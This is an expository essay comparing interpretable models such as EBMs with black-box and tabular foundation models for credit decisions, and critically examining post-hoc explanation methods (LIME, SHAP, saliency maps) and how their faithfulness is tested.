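With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM are nearly tied, with ratings of 1,192 and 1,184. Choosing better settings and averaging several versions adds 227 points to LightGBM's rating but only 63 to the EBM's. An analyst who compares the two only at their default settings may therefore conclude that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy, while one who tunes them finds that it does. CatBoost, another program that boosts trees, outperforms the EBM even without tuning, with a default rating of 1,361.

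One possible reason is that LightGBM has more to adjust. Its settings control how many features a tree can combine, and the best number differs between data sets. An EBM is additive whatever its settings, which protects it from some bad choices but also limits how much tuning can improve it.

The EBM's best entry may be slightly less readable than a single EBM because it averages several models. Averaging the scores of ten GAMs gives another GAM, whose curves are the averages of the originals, but averaging their probabilities, as is common, gives a model that is no longer exactly a sum of curves. A bank that wants one set of curves to print might do better to look at the tuned EBM, which has a rating of 1,220 without the extra averaging.

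The gap also depends on the type of task. On the 38 classification data sets, LightGBM's tuned ensemble leads the EBM's by 114 points, an expected win rate of 66%. On the 13 regression data sets, it leads by 365 points, or 89%. With default settings, the EBM leads LightGBM on classification by about 60 points. The EBM is therefore better suited to the bank's decision about whom to lend to than to a forecast of how much each borrower will repay.

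EBMs do poorly on regression here, although Billa and colleagues found them near the top. Their study included no black-box models, so an EBM could lead the interpretable methods and still fall well short of LightGBM.

### The size of the errors

A win rate measures how often one model beats another, but not by how much. A model that is slightly worse on every data set would have a win rate of zero. The size of the accuracy gap matters more to the bank than how often it occurs.

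The last column of the table, improvability, is a better guide to how much accuracy a model loses. evaluma's *Distance from the Best*, part of the documentation for a model-ranking program, defines improvability as the average percentage by which a model would have to cut its error to match the best model on each data set. The EBM would have to cut its error by 20.6% on average, and LightGBM by 17.1%.

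TabArena uses AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, so the error can be taken as 1 − AUC. If the best model for the bank's loans has an AUC of 0.80, its error is 0.20. A model with the EBM's average improvability would then have an error of 0.20/(1 − 0.206) = 0.252, and an AUC of about 0.75. The same calculation gives an AUC of 0.76 for LightGBM, 0.79 for Kumo-Tabular and 0.70 for the linear model.

LightGBM would beat the EBM 71% of the time, but the difference in this example is about 0.01 AUC. Moving from a linear model to an EBM gains five times as much. Plenty of banks would accept a loss of 0.01 in exchange for curves they can check. The EBM's loss against the best models of 2026 is about 0.04, which is harder for a lender with many customers to dismiss.

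This example is only a rough guide, because the average mixes very different problems. When the best model is nearly perfect, tiny differences become large percentages. Raising the AUC from 0.998 to 0.999, for instance, halves the error. When outcomes are noisy, as with loans, even the best model makes many errors, so the percentages are likely to be smaller. The regression figures also use a different measure of error. A bank can find out how much accuracy it would lose only by training both kinds of model on its older loans and comparing them on newer ones.

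### Tabular foundation models

The two models at the top of the table are tabular foundation models. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that developers train once on an enormous number of artificial tables and users then apply to their own tables. LightGBM and the EBM, by contrast, learn from scratch on each new data set.

Cheng and colleagues make the artificial tables with a program that draws a random network of causes and effects and gives each point a random function of the points that feed into it. The program then turns some points into columns and one into the outcome to predict. Training adjusts the neural network's parameters so that, given many rows with outcomes and some without, it fills in the missing outcomes well. It can then do the same for real data. The bank supplies its past loans and a new application together, and the neural network returns a prediction without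 any change to its parameters.

TabPFN-3.5, from the German company Prior Labs, is an unusual black box because its roughly 220 million parameters are the same whether the table is about loans or wine, so reading them would reveal nothing about credit. Whatever the network computes about the bank's borrowers exists only while it is processing their records. Cheng and colleagues mention a study of the inner workings of such networks, which found that quite different designs make predictions by simple comparisons of similarity. These comparisons are still hard to interpret as references to similar past borrowers, because the network first converts each row into a long list of numbers and then compares those lists.

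Foundation models have widened the performance gap between the EBM and the best models. When Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena in 2025, the top three entries on the main leaderboard were LightGBM and two neural networks that need training on each data set. Foundation models were already ahead on small data sets, but the versions available then could not handle many of the larger ones. In the October 2026 ratings, the best of those three entries is 221 points above the EBM, while Kumo-Tabular is 703 points above it. A 703-point gap means the EBM would be expected to beat Kumo-Tabular on about one data set in 51.

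The top-ranked foundation model changes quickly. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published in September, ranks the company's own models first out of 89 on TabArena. In the October table, TabPFN-3.5 is fourth, behind LimiX-2 and two versions of Kumo-Tabular, although the table omits the variant that Prior Labs considers its most accurate. Most of these ratings come from the developers' own submissions or reports, and TabArena's data sets are public, so developers can test their models on them during development. Still, at least ten foundation models are several hundred points above the EBM, and a flaw in one of them is unlikely to explain the gap.

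The gap may be smaller in practice than on TabArena, which includes only data sets whose rows can reasonably be split at random into training and test cases. A bank, by contrast, has to train on old loans and predict new ones, and the economy may have changed in between. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark from some of the same researchers, has 142 data sets and includes predictions about later periods and about groups absent from the training data.

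Prior Labs reports that ordinary neural networks, carefully tuned and averaged, still do best there on data from later periods, on new groups and on very large tables. When the company left out the large tables, TabPFN-3.5 matched its best rivals on later periods and new groups. So it isn't clear how much of TabPFN-3.5's shortfall comes from the passage of time and how much from the size of the data.

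The BeyondArena results reproduced by Cheng and colleagues include linear models but no EBM. LightGBM's expected win rate against the linear models is 80%, compared with 92% on TabArena. This is only a hint that simple models are at less of a disadvantage when the future differs from the past, because the two collections also differ in other ways, such as the amount of text in the tables.

Neither kind of model clearly needs less computing power. Cheng and colleagues used roughly 2,700 to 3,500 hours of processor time on AI chips to train their model, but it doesn't need retraining for each new table. An EBM must be trained on every data set, but then only has to look up a few numbers to make a prediction. Prior Labs says its model can score new rows in well under a second once it has processed the training data, but the user has to run or rent a program far larger than an EBM.

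### Using a black box to build a better GAM

If a foundation model captures a pattern in the data that an EBM misses, it may be possible to transfer that pattern to the EBM through distillation, in which a simpler model learns from a more complex one.

Distillation can help training pick a better generalized additive model (GAM), but if no GAM fits the problem well, distillation can't help unless it also changes what the GAM is allowed to contain.

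Jia and colleagues, who include Caruana, use a foundation model to decide which combinations of features should get their own term in an EBM. Their method, TabDistill, first gives the data to TabPFN-2, an early version of TabPFN. For each case, it then hides different sets of features, up to 500 times, and observes how the prediction changes. If hiding two features together has an effect that their separate effects don't account for, the model must be using them in combination. TabDistill counts which combinations turn up most often and passes the top few to the EBM, which learns their shape from the real data. The choice of combinations is the only part of the finished model that comes from TabPFN-2.

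They tested this on 79 data sets with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features, adding between one and eight combinations. They ranked nine ways of choosing the combinations from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). TabDistill's average rank was 3.5 on regression and 3.1 on classification, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST, the standard method. TabDistill's advantage was greatest with only a few combinations, when the EBM is easiest to read.

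They also compared the improved EBM, an interpretable model, with black boxes, using only small regression data sets. They ranked six models by average absolute error. TabPFN, the foundation model that had helped to build the EBM, came first with an average rank of 1.6. The EBM with four added combinations averaged 2.3, ahead of the widely used XGBoost at 3.3.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to TabDistill, because the comparison with black boxes does not include an ordinary EBM, which might also have beaten XGBoost. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences, so the remaining gap to TabPFN could be trivial or large. TabPFN-2 is well behind the leading models of October 2026. A stronger model might find better combinations for the EBM, but would also be harder for it to match.

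TabDistill can also choose combinations of three features, which FAST cannot. A term that combines card use, income and age may improve the predictions, but the bank would need a separate grid for each age group to show it. An EBM with enough of these terms could approach the accuracy of a foundation model, but it could also become about as hard to interpret.

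## Do explanations added afterwards avoid the trade-off?

A bank that gives each applicant a post-hoc explanation can keep its black-box model and lose no accuracy. If these explanations were faithful, the bank would have little reason to accept the lower accuracy of an EBM. LIME, SHAP and gradient saliency maps are among the most widely used post-hoc methods. All three produce feature attributions, but they compute quite different quantities.

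### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME relies on the idea that a model may behave simply near one case even if it is complicated overall.

To explain why the bank's model refused an applicant, LIME makes up several thousand applications by randomly altering hers. It runs the model on each of them and records the output. It then gives each invented application a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the real one:

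weight = exp(−D²/σ²)

The user sets σ, which controls what counts as near. If σ is 1, an application at a distance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78, and one at a distance of 2 gets 0.02. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the recorded outputs, using only a few features and counting errors more on applications with higher weights. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation.

The choice of σ can change the answer completely. Suppose the bank's model gives one low risk score to everyone whose debt payments are below 40% of income and one high score to everyone above, and the applicant is at 48%. With a small σ, LIME mostly compares her with invented people between about 45% and 51%. The model gives them all the same score, so LIME reports that her debts made no difference. With a larger σ, LIME includes people below 40% and reports that her debts mattered a lot. The second answer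 is more useful to her, but LIME cannot identify which σ will produce the more useful answer.

The invented applications are also random, so two runs can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME. Using more samples helps but takes longer. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds and 5,000 samples to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes to explain one by a large image network.

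### SHAP

LIME's coefficients need not add up to any particular total. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who worked together.

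Let v(S) be the output we would expect from the model if we knew only the features in the set S. If there are p features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when we learn feature i after learning those in S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i if we learn the features in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that feature i makes, over all possible orders.

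Suppose a model uses only income and debts to predict the probability that an applicant will fail to repay. Its average output is 0.20. The expected output is 0.30 if we know only her income and 0.40 if we know only her debts. With both, it is 0.70. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Change from income | Change from debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Debts first | 0.30 | 0.20 |
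| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Income gets 0.20 and debts get 0.30, which add up to the 0.50 difference between 0.70 and 0.20.

These two numbers don't show the interaction between her income and her debts. Her income alone raises the expected risk by 0.10 and her debts alone raise it by 0.20, for a total of 0.30. The remaining 0.20 comes from having a low income and high debts at the same time, and the Shapley formula splits it equally between the two features.

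A second model might have no interaction, with the applicant's income always adding 0.20 to her risk and her debts always adding 0.30. It would give the same attributions but lead to different advice. If she reduced her debts to a typical level, her risk would fall to about 0.30 under the first model and 0.40 under the second. A bank that lends to people with a risk below 0.35 would then accept her only under the first model.

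### What does it mean not to know a feature?

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions for attributions that add up in this way. The attributions and the average must sum to the model's output, and a missing feature must get zero. The third condition, consistency, is that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this uniqueness holds only for a given v, and that the choice of v matters.

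A model that takes both income and debts as inputs cannot run on income alone, so SHAP fills in the debts and averages the results. It can take the debts from borrowers with the same income as the applicant or from all borrowers. Suppose the model's output depends only on debts, and it gives the applicant a risk of 0.70, compared with an average of 0.20. People with her income tend to have high debts, so their average risk is 0.40. If SHAP fills in debts from people with the same income, knowing her income raises the expected output from 0.20 to 0.40, and income gets an attribution of 0.10. If SHAP fills in debts from all borrowers, income gets an attribution of zero.

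The first method credits a feature the model never uses, much like Rudin's imitation model, which predicted arrest from race. The second avoids this, but it can test the model on combinations that hardly exist, such as a very low income with a very large mortgage. The model's predictions may be strange in these cases because it had none like them to learn from.

In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) describe this as the difference between explanations that are "true to the data" and "true to the model". Their program estimates Shapley values from a table of inputs and outputs, without running the model. They acknowledge that models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values, so the program doesn't try to recover those of any particular model. Its estimates could help an outsider who has no access to the bank's model, but they would not show the applicant what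 that model did with her application.

SHAP also requires a lot of computing power. The number of sets S doubles with each extra feature, and with 20 features there are about a million. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast for every model as features are added. Some models, such as boosted trees, have shortcuts. For others, Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of sets. It fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but with weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

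### Gradient saliency maps

For an image, the features are usually pixels, and people show the attributions as a picture called a saliency map. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the score for one label, such as "husky", would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A program runs the image through the neural network, then works backwards through the layers from that score to calculate the effect of every pixel. It then colours the pixels by the size of their effect. This takes about as long as running the network a few times.

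A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If the network already gives "husky" a probability of 99.9%, slightly changing any pixel barely affects that probability, even if the dog's face determined the classification. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the image, which gives a cleaner map. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference such as a black image, turns it into the real one in small steps, and adds up each pixel's effects along the way. Like SHAP's attributions, the results add up to the difference in output between the real image and the reference.

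Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an image matter but not what the network does with them. She reprints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". They look almost the same, because such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label. Researchers who print only the map for the correct label make the method look more informative than it is. Researchers can also detect an uninformative map by scrambling the network's parameters and checking whether the map changes.

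### Is an explanation that is right 90% of the time good enough?

Rudin also makes a more general argument against surrogates, simple models built to imitate a black box. Suppose a small decision tree gives the same answer as the bank's network for 90% of applicants. It is wrong about the network for the other 10%. Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people cannot trust the explanations, and so cannot trust the black box either.

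The bank can partly avoid this problem. It has both models, so it can check whether they agree about a particular applicant and withhold the tree's explanation if they don't. But the tree may also reach the same decision as the network for a different reason, and comparing outputs would not reveal this. The overall rate of agreement can also be misleading. If the network refuses 10% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody agrees with it 90% of the time, but is wrong about every applicant who was refused and might ask why.

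LIME is less vulnerable to the argument because it fits a new surrogate for each applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful without describing the whole model, and they aim only for it to be faithful near the case in question. They also accept that no linear explanation will be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even near that case. LIME can measure how well the surrogate fits the invented cases and warn the user when the fit is poor.

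A partial explanation can be enough for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell whether messages came from an online forum about Christianity or one about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. They checked the training data and found "Posting" in 22% of the messages, 99% of which were from the atheism forum. LIME did not have to describe the model fully, only to suggest something they could check. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of finding errors.

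The applicant can also use a partial explanation, as long as somebody can test it. If the bank says it rejected her because of her debts, a reviewer can enter a lower debt figure, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. She needs the bank or a regulator to do this, because she cannot run the model herself.

An auditor can investigate a suspicious attribution, but one that raises no concerns is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because somebody can build a biased model whose attributions look harmless. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes that an audit based on post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model is fair.

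### Different methods give different explanations

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan for which a bankruptcy had made refusal more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another.

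Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients. On a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk categories from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a German data set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. They disagreed even more on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words.

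The results for photographs depended on the size of the features. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Suppose a linear model adds 0.03 to an applicant's score for each percentage point of income that she spends on debt payments. The gradient for debts is 0.03 for everyone. SHAP multiplies 0.03 by the difference between her debts and the average, so debts get a value of zero if hers are average. In that case, the gradient might rank debts first, while SHAP would rank them last. The gradient shows how her score would change if her debts changed, whereas SHAP values depend on how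 her debts set her apart from other people.

Some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found fits this account. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which also measures the effect of a small change. Integrated Gradients agreed well with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input value. But the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

When explanations conflict, it would be sensible to choose the method that answers the question at hand. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and the gradient multiplied by the input 7.0% of the time. In 33% of cases, they cited a method's theory or how recently it was published, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

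In another 32% of cases, people chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. This favors plausible explanations over faithful ones. It also defeats one purpose of explaining a model, because someone who discards surprising explanations would probably have discarded one showing that a model associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

Krishna and colleagues also report that, of only 14 practitioners, 12 (86%) either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements between explanations in their own work or did not know how to resolve them. The other two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful.

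### What SHAP cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some methods cannot reliably answer the question that an applicant is most likely to ask, which is what would happen if one of her inputs changed. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data:

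φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, the method gives each feature the attribution it would give if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear, while LIME and the plain gradient are not complete.

Two models can give an input the same attribution even though a small change in that input would move their predictions in opposite directions. Suppose a model predicts risk from debts alone, and its prediction is 0.70 for the applicant and 0.20 on average across borrowers. Any complete method must attribute the difference of 0.50 to debts. In one such model, risk rises steadily with debts, so paying off a little would lower her predicted risk. In another, risk dips just above her level of debt, so paying off a little would raise it.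 The average can be 0.20 in both models because it depends mostly on borrowers whose debts are far from hers.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that, under two conditions, a model can have any given attribution together with any given behaviour near the applicant. First, the feature must take a continuous range of values around the applicant's, and the baseline must include some cases outside the range of changes being considered. Second, the class of possible models must include models that combine any behaviour of interest within that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately sized neural networks satisfy this second condition.

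It follows that nobody can use the attribution alone to tell two such behaviours apart with any guarantee of beating a guess. Let sensitivity be the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity the probability of not reporting it when it is absent. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and a coin flip already achieves equality, with 0.5 for both.

Both probabilities are for the worst model in the class, so a guarantee can fail because of a model that training would never produce. The theorem therefore does not show that SHAP is useless for ordinary models.

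Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

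SHAP is meant to compare a case with the average, not to predict the effect of changing that case, but people do use it for such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

An EBM has the same limitation if the applicant sees only one number per feature. If card use adds 1.2 to her score, she cannot tell whether the curve is rising or falling at that point. But the bank can show her the whole curve. With a black box, the effect of card use may depend on all of her other inputs, so there may be no single curve to show.

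Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times with different inputs instead. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. A bank that only wants to know whether lower debts would help this applicant can enter several lower figures and look at the outputs, which takes far fewer runs.

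### When is an attribution informative?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the criticism to more methods. They start with all the functions that the bank's model could be, given what we know about it. The model's output for the applicant rules out some of them. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the remaining functions to a less complex set. A set is more complex the better its functions can fit random labels.

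By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if we know only that the model is a smooth function, but gradients become informative if there are limits on how steep and how curved the function is. SHAP is uninformative if we know only that the model is a decision tree, but becomes informative if the tree is shallow.

The gradient gives the exact effect of a very small change, so Günther and colleagues' claim that these explanations provide no tangible information about complex models is too strong as a general statement. But the applicant probably needs to make a larger change. Suppose she spends 48% of her income on debt payments, and at that level her risk rises by 2 percentage points for each extra point of income spent on them. She can't work out from this rate alone what her risk would be if she cut her payments to 40%.

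If the bank also guarantees that this rate changes by at most 0.1 for each point of income, the rate must stay above 1.2 down to 40%, and her risk must fall by at least 12.8 percentage points. This guarantee makes the gradient useful to her. Günther and colleagues doubt that current post-hoc explanations, without such additions, would satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

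Other recent evidence is more favourable. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) tested whether SHAP and LIME could find the features that mattered to six models. Removing SHAP's top five features changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, and removing LIME's top five changed them by 16.3 points, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. This doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, because removing a feature is close to what SHAP computes, and a method can identify the features a model relies on without showing what a small change to one of them would do.

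It is still unclear whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found LIME the most robust of three methods and Kernel SHAP the least, although LIME had low faithfulness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME on artificial data. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes several measures of faithfulness that rank the same two explanations differently.

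### Retraining can change the explanation

Even an attribution that is faithful to the model may depend on chance. Income and the debt-to-income ratio are usually correlated, so a model can often predict about equally well by relying mainly on either one. The Rashomon set then contains models that rank the two features in opposite orders, and randomness in training may decide which model the bank gets. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a case in which SHAP ranks income above the debt ratio in roughly half of 20 retrained models and below it in the rest.

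They conclude that, when features are correlated in this way, no method can rank every feature, be faithful to each model and give the same ranking after retraining. This is because if two models rely on the features in opposite orders, a faithful ranking has to differ between them. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers. It concerns the importance of features across a whole data set, so explanations for individual applicants may be more or less stable.

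Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between features that cannot be separated. This is a sensible way to learn which features help predict repayment, but the average describes the whole group of models rather than the one that refused the applicant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also notes that faithful post-hoc explanations can be arbitrary because of the Rashomon effect. An EBM's curves can also change when the bank retrains it, but the curves it shows are exactly the ones it uses.

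### Training a model to be easier to explain

A bank could instead train its black box so that post-hoc explanations work better. It could limit how steep or curved the learned function is, which would make gradients informative in the sense of Günther and colleagues. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* describes training a neural network so that different explanation methods agree more about it, with a setting that controls how much weight training gives to agreement.

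Either approach restricts the model and may lower its accuracy, as requiring interpretability can, so post-hoc explanations lose their original advantage. A network could also meet the extra requirement while both methods leave out the same interaction between income and debts, so agreement between the methods does not show that their explanations are faithful.

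## How do researchers test whether an explanation is good?

Researchers want tests that do not depend on whether an explanation looks sensible. Comparing two explanation methods is not enough, because they can agree and both be wrong, and when they disagree, people often choose the explanation that matches their intuition. A strange explanation may still describe the model correctly. If a post-hoc method shows that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's predicted risk of dying, a doctor could easily blame the method when the fault is in the model.

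### Three levels of testing

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complain that researchers largely judge interpretability by intuition. They propose three levels of testing.

The least expensive tests, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call functionally-grounded, involve no human participants. Researchers instead compute a proxy for quality, such as the number of questions in a decision tree or the change in a model's output when they delete the inputs that an explanation marks as important. A computer can check thousands of explanations this way, but the proxy doesn't measure whether anyone understands them. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore think these tests are most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments have already shown people can understand. They also accept them for immature methods and for cases where an experiment on people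 would be unethical.

In human-grounded tests, people who usually have no special training do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or using an explanation to predict what the model will do. These tests are fairly cheap and can show whether people understand an explanation, but not whether it would help a loan officer make better decisions on real applications.

In an application-grounded test, the intended users do their real work or something close to it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider success in such a test strong evidence, because the test directly measures how well the system serves its purpose. They recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones written by people. These experiments are expensive, and a result for loan officers may not apply to doctors. They also don't show that an explanation is faithful to the model, since it might help loan officers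 merely by making them slow down and look at the file again.

### Deleting the important words

Suppose a model gives a film review a 90% probability of being negative, and an explanation highlights a few words as the reason. A researcher can test the explanation by deleting those words and running the model again. If the probability falls to 40%, the words mattered. She then runs the model on the highlighted words alone. If the probability is 85%, those words were nearly enough by themselves to produce the original score.

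DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turn these two checks into measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer for the text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r) = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone) = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency, which, despite its name, measures how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the highlighted words.

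An explanation that highlighted the whole review would score perfectly on sufficiency and very well on comprehensiveness, so researchers have to control the length of explanations. For methods that give every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

ERASER contains seven collections of text in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. DeYoung and colleagues can therefore also measure how well each explanation matches those passages, which is a measure of plausibility. These are their results for film reviews:

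| Method | Match with people's markings | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME matched people's markings hardly better than random scores did, but deleting the words it picked had the largest effect on the model. Attention matched the markings best in five of the seven collections, but in all seven, deleting the words it picked affected the model less than deleting those picked by LIME or the gradient. Anyone who chose a method by its agreement with people would often have picked the one that scored worst on this test of faithfulness.

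LIME has an advantage on this test because it explains text predictions in a similar way, by removing words and observing the output. Comprehensiveness scores can also be unfairly low. If a review calls a film "dull" twice and the explanation highlights only one instance, deleting that instance may barely change the output, even though the model used it.

To remove a feature from tabular data, a researcher has to replace its value with another. For the debts on a loan application, this could be zero, the average or another borrower's figure. Zero debt makes any applicant look better, while the average makes some look worse. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines this choice in tests that remove or add features in order of importance, and argues that it strongly affects how attribution methods rank.

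### Retraining after deletion

Film reviews with words removed are unlike anything in the model's training data, so its confidence may drop simply because the text is unusual, whichever words are missing.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show how large this effect can be. They took a network that correctly labelled 76.68% of photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to label them, so the original network had failed mainly because it wasn't trained on pictures like these.

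Researchers can test an attribution method, which ranks an image's pixels by importance, with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, overwrite the top-ranked fraction, train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. If the method has found the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall further than when the same fraction is overwritten at random.

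On three collections of photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of the gradient) did no better than removing pixels at random, and generally did worse. SmoothGrad, which takes more computing because it averages 15 maps, was no improvement. A version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging did far better than random removal. When the model was not retrained, the three basic methods had all appeared to work.

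Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR doesn't test the original model. Suppose a bank's model relies on the debt-to-income ratio, and an explanation correctly identifies the ratio as important. If the bank deletes the ratio and retrains, the new model can get the same information from income and monthly payments. Accuracy stays the same, and the correct explanation appears to be wrong. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing more and more features, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

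They defend retraining with an artificial data set in which only four of 16 features carry information about the outcome. They ranked the features in reverse order of importance, so the 12 uninformative ones came first. Without retraining, deleting the top-ranked features quickly made the model worse, which made a completely wrong ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held up until all 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) had been deleted and only the informative ones remained.

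This example can also support the opposite conclusion. The data formula adds the same large random disturbance to all 16 features. A good linear model would use the twelve uninformative features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore probably did depend on the twelve, as deleting them correctly showed. ROAR is better at finding which features carry information about the outcome, so it is better suited to testing whether an explanation is true to the data than whether it is true to the model.

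*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of missing image pixels as clues to the answer. If a method marks exactly the pixels that make up a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole. This may be one reason why some methods do worse than random removal. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR also has a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is.

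ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified sets of photographs and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in total. Few banks would train anywhere near that many models to check one explanation method, although retraining a small model on tabular data takes much less time.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods produce maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sudden changes in brightness. A saliency map may look convincing because it traces the outline of the object in a photograph, but an edge detector does that without using the network at all.

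To test whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned, researchers replaced the network's parameters with random numbers one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the map after each step. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that reflected that learning should have changed completely.

Gradient maps changed when researchers randomized the network's parameters, and so did maps from GradCAM, a method that makes a coarse map from one of the network's later layers. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map throughout, as did a combination of Guided Backprop and GradCAM. Because these last two methods give practically the same map for a network with random parameters, their maps could not help anyone find an error in the network.

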